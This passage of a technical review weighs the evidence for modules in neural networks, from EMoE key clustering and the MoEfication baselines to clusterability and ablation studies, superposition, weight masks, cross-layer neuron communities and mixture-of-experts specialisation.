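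The largest reported gain comes from T5-Base trained on six tasks at once, a set-up Qiu and colleagues chose because tasks that share a model are more likely to interfere with each other. The average score rose from 65.73 to 73.29 when the model ran 8 of 32 clusters. Almost two thirds of that increase came from WSC, where the model decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun. Judging by the scores, the WSC test set had only 52 questions, of which the baseline got 18 right and EMoE 33. Because the answers are yes or no, reversing every baseline answer would have given 34. Without WSC, the gain falls from 7.6 points to 3.3, and the other three EMoE settings range from 0.6 points below the baseline to 2.3 above it. Several of the other test sets are also tiny, with 28 questions in one and 50 in another.

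EMoE also helped a much larger model, Llama2-7B. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, updating all of its weights, and tested it on MMLU. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score slightly, from 46.79% to 46.5%. EMoE raised it to 48.08% with 16 of 64 clusters active and to 47.44% with 32 active.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a score near 47% a standard error of 0.4 points. The error in the differences is probably smaller because all versions answered the same questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain gains of 1.58 and 0.94 points. Variation between random seeds might explain them, since the paper gives no standard deviations for these scores. The paper also reports no results with random clusters for Llama2-7B, so these results suggest that the training method may scale, but they do not show that the key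 clusters are the reason for the gains.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

NAACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted the EMoE paper in 2024, but no independent group seems to have published a replication of its comparison between key and random clusters. In newer work with a different aim, *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) pre-train a mixture of experts to become modular, so their results cannot show what structure ordinary training produces in the keys.

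The closest thing to a replication is a set of baselines by Guo and colleagues. They used the MoEfication method to split BERT-Large into 8 or 16 clusters, then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks with three seeds per setting, running between one and eight clusters for each token. With the best learning rate for each task, running all 8 of 8 clusters gave an average score of 81.37. Running one, two or four of the 8 gave 81.26, 81.73 and 81.77 respectively.

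The benefit of skipping clusters is therefore between −0.1 and 0.4 points, consistent with the 0.25 that EMoE's trained router gained on the same model. This is small compared with the effect of changing the settings, which moved scores by up to 3.0 points on RTE and 1.3 on CoLA. The comparison is only approximate because these baselines weight each cluster's output by a trained score, so the layer does not compute exactly what the original did, even with all eight clusters running. The baselines also did not include random clusters, so the evidence that key clusters train better than random ones still comes from the six BERT-Large tasks.

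## What would count as genuine modularity

Most of the evidence for key clusters concerns co-activation, which is a weak standard for a module. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes a much stricter ideal, in which every subtask is necessary for good performance, exactly one group of neurons carries out each subtask, and no group carries out more than one.

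No trained network is likely to meet this ideal, but it suggests what to test. The number and sizes of the modules should come from the network, not from the clustering algorithm. Neurons should have stronger links within their module than outside it. Damage to a module should impair one function and spare the others. Modules should also meet these criteria better than random groups of neurons or groups from an untrained network would. This last criterion is the easiest to meet, and key clusters have partly met it, since neurons with similar preferences gather in them more than they do in an untrained model.

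### A natural number and size

Balanced k-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for, all of the same size, and its error cannot show which number is right. Other measures can. One is the modularity score $Q$ from network science, which *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare tokens, applies to groups of neurons. Let $A_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ the total strength of neuron $i$'s links, and $w$ the total strength of all links. Then

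$$Q=\frac{1}{2w}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{d_i\,d_j}{2w}\right]$$

The subtracted term is the link strength expected if each neuron kept its total link strength but the links were placed at random. Suppose six neurons form two triangles joined by a single link, and all seven links have strength 1. Treating each triangle as a cluster gives a $Q$ of 0.36, putting all six neurons in one cluster gives 0, and leaving each on its own gives −0.17. $Q$ is therefore highest for the two triangles, and the number of clusters does not have to be set in advance.

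One could compute $Q$ for a layer's co-activation graph at different numbers of clusters. The values would need to be compared with those from random graphs, because searching for the best partition gives a positive $Q$ even for random graphs. MoEfication and EMoE did not choose their numbers of clusters this way.

Zhang and colleagues concede part of this objection in their paper on emergent modularity. They chose a mixture of experts as a promising candidate because nobody can try every grouping, and they write that it is "not the only possible modular structure". Real modules could differ in size, or small ones could combine into larger ones. Zhang and colleagues also admit that the functions they studied overlap and that transformers may need their own functional categories.

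This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about equal sizes, because functions that gather even in a crude partition should gather more in a better one. But it leaves the number and size of the modules unknown, and a hypothesis that allows any number, size and hierarchy of modules is hard to refute.

### Stronger links inside than outside

A feed-forward layer has no weights between its own neurons, so any links must run through other layers. When neuron $i$ adds its contribution $a_iv_i$ to the token's vector, the pre-activation of a neuron $j$ in a later layer changes by roughly $a_i\,(v_i\cdot k_j)$, ignoring normalisation and the layers in between. A module with strong internal links would therefore need value vectors that match the keys of its own later neurons. Key clustering does not use value vectors and treats each layer separately, so it cannot detect these links or those that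 run through attention.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured links in image classifiers. They treated each network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose link strengths are the absolute values of the weights. They then divided it into clusters $X_1,\dots,X_m$ and computed the normalised cut

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{W(X_j,\bar X_j)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_j)}$$

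where $W(X_j,\bar X_j)$ is the total strength of the links that leave cluster $X_j$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_j)$ adds up the link strengths of all its neurons. In the example with two triangles, each triangle has seven link ends, one of which leads outside, so the n-cut is 2/7. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that leads outside.

As a baseline, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again. The table shows results for ten networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The researchers trained them with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, and removed 90% of the weights. The column for a random division is an estimate that assumes the clusters have equal total link strength.

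| Number of clusters | Links leading outside: random division | Shuffled weights, clustered | Trained network, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 46% |
| 7 | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 67% |

All ten networks beat all 320 of their shuffled versions at each of these numbers, so the structure is real. But most of the improvement over a random division also appears in the shuffled networks, because a network with few remaining weights is easy to cut. With seven or ten clusters, most of the link strength runs between clusters. The result was similar for four, seven and ten clusters and disappeared only with two, so it does not identify a natural number of modules.

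The evidence is weaker for networks that keep all their weights. Ten smaller networks had an average n-cut of 10.02, compared with 10.04 after shuffling, and only two were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled versions. VGG networks, a common type of image classifier, were no more clusterable after training on small photographs than before, unless the researchers removed weights. However, six larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

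In an experiment relating links to function, Filan and colleagues placed two images side by side and trained networks to add their class numbers, a task that rewards processing each half separately. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks trained on two images of the same class, though the n-cuts themselves were no lower.

These results are moderate evidence for modules in image classifiers, but they do not transfer easily to language models. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 research post, argues that graphs describe attention poorly because nothing determines how many tokens the graph should cover.

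### Damage confined to one function

The same post proposes a strict test of separability, in which a model stripped of everything except the parts that write code should continue a passage of Shakespeare with code. Even this test could mislead, because a change to the model's final output step might produce code while the rest of the model still processed Shakespeare. The post compared activations on ten texts in two OPT models and found no strong evidence for or against modules.

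Hod and colleagues ran a milder test on image classifiers. They clustered neurons by their weights, as Filan and colleagues had done, or by correlations between their activations. They then removed a cluster's neurons from one layer and compared the accuracy lost with the accuracy lost by removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Their score is $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is the accuracy lost by removing the cluster's neurons and $\mu$ is the average lost by removing a random group. A score of 1 means the two losses are equal, and a cluster that causes three times the average loss scores 1.5.

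In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, clusters ranked among the most damaging groups more often than expected by chance, but the average score was above 1 in only seven combinations. The methods evidently found some important clusters among many ordinary ones.

The damage spread across image classes. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the classes that each removal harmed most and least, and the average score for this gap was below 1 in all 20 combinations. In VGG-16, one of the networks trained on ImageNet, removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group, but the damage was more evenly spread over the classes.

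This counts against modules for single classes, though a class may be the wrong function to look for. A group that detects wheels or fur would serve several classes. Hod and colleagues found support for this by generating images designed to excite a whole cluster. In VGG-16 and the similar VGG-19, these images excited clusters about 10% to 20% more strongly than comparable images excited random groups. Clusters based on weights did about as well as those based on activations, which is encouraging for key clustering. But in a VGG network trained on small photographs, only the activation-based clusters were clearly better than random.

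*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence for confined damage in language models. Its 46 tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. The researchers found each task's most influential neurons by comparing pairs of nearly identical inputs with different answers, such as "the key" and "the keys". On average, the top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% when they were in different domains.

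Disrupting a language task's top neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on other domains by less than 0.5. The separation was less clear for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points on other social reasoning tasks and 2.0 points on other domains. GPT-2, an early model that could not solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. Since GPT-2 processed the same texts, shared vocabulary alone probably does not explain the finer divisions in the larger models.

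These results are strong evidence for specialised neurons but do not show that a whole model divides into modules. Even if the 46 lists had no neurons in common, they would cover only 4.6% of the model. The four domains also relied on many of the same middle and late layers, but on largely different neurons. This favours looking for groups within a layer, as key clustering does, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the neurons' keys were similar.

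### Superposition

Superposition lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. It produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

Suppose a layer with four neurons represents six features. Each feature can activate a different pair of neurons, such as 1 and 2 for one feature and 1 and 3 for another. Every neuron then responds to three features. If only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it. If the features for {1, 2} and {3, 4} are both present, all four neurons fire, just as they would for {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

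There are three ways to divide these neurons into two clusters of two. Each keeps two features whole and splits the other four. Removing the cluster {1, 2} eliminates one feature, leaves one intact and damages the other four, so no partition can confine the damage to one function.

The keys do not help either. If each feature has its own input direction, at right angles to the others, neuron 1's key can be the sum of the directions for its three features:

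$$k_1=f_{12}+f_{13}+f_{14},\qquad k_2=f_{12}+f_{23}+f_{24}$$

These keys share one direction out of three, so their cosine is 1/3. The same is true of every other pair of neurons. K-means would still return two clusters, but the grouping would be arbitrary.

Real layers are less symmetrical than the example, and some neurons have much closer neighbours than others. The example still applies to any method that assigns each neuron to a single group. Allowing groups to overlap would avoid part of the problem. Clustering features instead of neurons would too, but finding the features requires another method, such as a sparse autoencoder.

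It is unclear how severe the problem is. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Cammarata that many neurons that appear to have unrelated meanings are in fact generalising across related patterns. If so, single neurons may be better units than the theory of superposition suggests.

### Grouping weights instead of neurons

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, raise a different objection to grouping neurons. Two functions can use the same neuron through different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than carry signals for both. Csordás and colleagues therefore looked for modules among individual weights.

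Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Training starts with a 90% chance of keeping each weight. It rewards good performance on one chosen function and penalises every weight the mask keeps, so the weights that remain should be the ones the function needs. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights and shows what the rest of the network can still do.

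In one experiment, networks learned to add two separate pairs of numbers, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. With the mask for the first pair, an ordinary feed-forward network got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second, which is chance level. With the mask inverted, it got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. An LSTM separated the two additions more cleanly, with 2% and 100% under the inverted mask.

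The networks had therefore learned addition twice, in two nearly separate sets of weights. In another experiment, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, and the networks shared more weights in the outer layers, even though the operations differ. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. These networks had separate parts but did not reuse them, and many people would also expect a module to be reused.

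They also applied masks to image classifiers. Removing the weights needed only for one class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected the others. A network without the weights for aeroplanes mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues instead found evenly spread damage. This difference suggests that some functions can be separated at the level of weights but not of neurons. However, the networks and methods differed, and a mask trained for a particular function is more likely to isolate it than a cluster formed without reference to that function.

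The findings for transformers are less favourable. Csordás and colleagues trained a small transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then fitted a mask using only some combinations of commands. The masked model did badly on other combinations that follow the same rules, so it must have used special weights for particular combinations instead of reusable parts. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) reports more success with small networks, including a tiny transformer, trained on five rules at once. In the small feed-forward networks, the extracted parts did best on their own rules but kept some accuracy on others, so they were specialised but not fully separate.

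### Modules that span several layers

A function may also need neurons from several layers. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B into what they call communities, which can include neurons from any of 30 layers. They tested each community by measuring the change in the model's next-token probabilities as KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

A community is necessary for a prediction if removing it causes a divergence of at least 0.7. It is sufficient if the divergence stays at or below 0.2 when only its neurons and the "always on" neurons are left in the tested layers. Removing the community too, so that only the "always on" neurons are left, must change the prediction. Otherwise a community could pass because those layers did not matter.

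One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes after the word "an" words that begin with a vowel. In tests on 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. Removing any one of the six did very little, because the neurons largely duplicate one another's effect.

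Key clustering could not have found this community, because each layer contains only one of its neurons. Other communities ranged from two neurons that suppress the word "fraction" to 42 neurons, in four layers, for multiplication. Most had fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers. If these are typical, a cluster of 32 neurons in one layer has too many neurons and covers too few layers.

The communities are good evidence that ordinary models contain small functional units, but they can overlap and don't divide up the whole model. The communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, and the contribution of at least twelve layers on only 3.3%. The researchers say the rest may involve computations spread over many neurons, or communities that their method missed.

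Yu and colleagues did divide all the feed-forward neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, into 5 to 20 modules. Their combined score multiplies the activity within modules by the balance of module sizes. For $N$ neurons, $M$ text samples and $K$ modules of equal size, the balance is

$$B=\frac{NM}{K^2}$$

Doubling the number of modules therefore cuts the balance to a quarter in any model. In the largest model, the balance fell from 145.2 million with five modules to 35.9 million with ten. The combined score can compare two partitions with the same number of modules, but it cannot show how many modules the model has.

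To test whether the modules were informative, Yu and colleagues predicted a text's category from the average activity of each module. With 15 modules in the largest model, they got 82.4% right, compared with 79.1% for ordinary k-means on the activations. The gain is modest. The main experiments also include no random groups or untrained models, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on the modules.

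Raising the number of modules from 10 to 20 in the three-billion-parameter model replaced a programming module with narrower ones for debugging and software systems. This fits the hierarchy that Zhang and colleagues suggested, but finer groups of texts would probably have narrower topics anyway. The study shows that broad topics activate different neurons, which is some evidence for modules but does not show that they are separable.

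In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) use "module" to mean an existing architectural component of a model rather than a group of neurons. They pruned Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna to find which components mattered for which datasets, and linked the datasets to cognitive skills. The components formed communities with distinct mixtures of skills, but the skills did not group into standard categories such as memory or language.

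Fine-tuning the community linked to a skill changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random set of components of the same size, but did not make the model clearly more accurate. Fine-tuning all the components worked best. These results weaken the case for large, separable regions in ordinary models, but they provide little evidence about key clusters, since one component can contain thousands of neurons with different functions.

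### Neurons in built-in experts

If ordinary layers were already highly modular, building experts into a model from the start might make little difference to its neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* found a difference when it tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. It trained simple classifiers on the activations of 1 to 64 neurons, and models with built-in experts had their largest advantage when the classifier could use only one neuron.

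Size does not seem to explain this. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Neurons were also more specific in models that ran a smaller share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B with about 6%, than in Mixtral-8x7B with 25%.

However, the comparison is biased towards experts. For each concept, the study took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to succeed. It also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

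The experts' functions were narrower than subjects such as biology. One expert, for example, closed brackets in LaTeX. Testing key clusters against broad categories might therefore miss such functions. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) makes experts even smaller, with a single neuron each.

Even built-in experts may not be separable. When Wang and colleagues kept only 32 of the 128 experts in a standard mixture of experts, performance fell by more than 10%, to below that of an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters. EMO, which they trained to be modular, lost about 1% with 32 experts and 3% with 16. They conclude that a model has to learn modularity during training and that selecting experts afterwards cannot recover it.

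This weakens the case for separable modules in ordinary layers, whose training encourages them even less. But the evidence is indirect, because routers in standard mixtures of experts are usually trained to spread tokens evenly, which may prevent related functions from being concentrated in a few experts.
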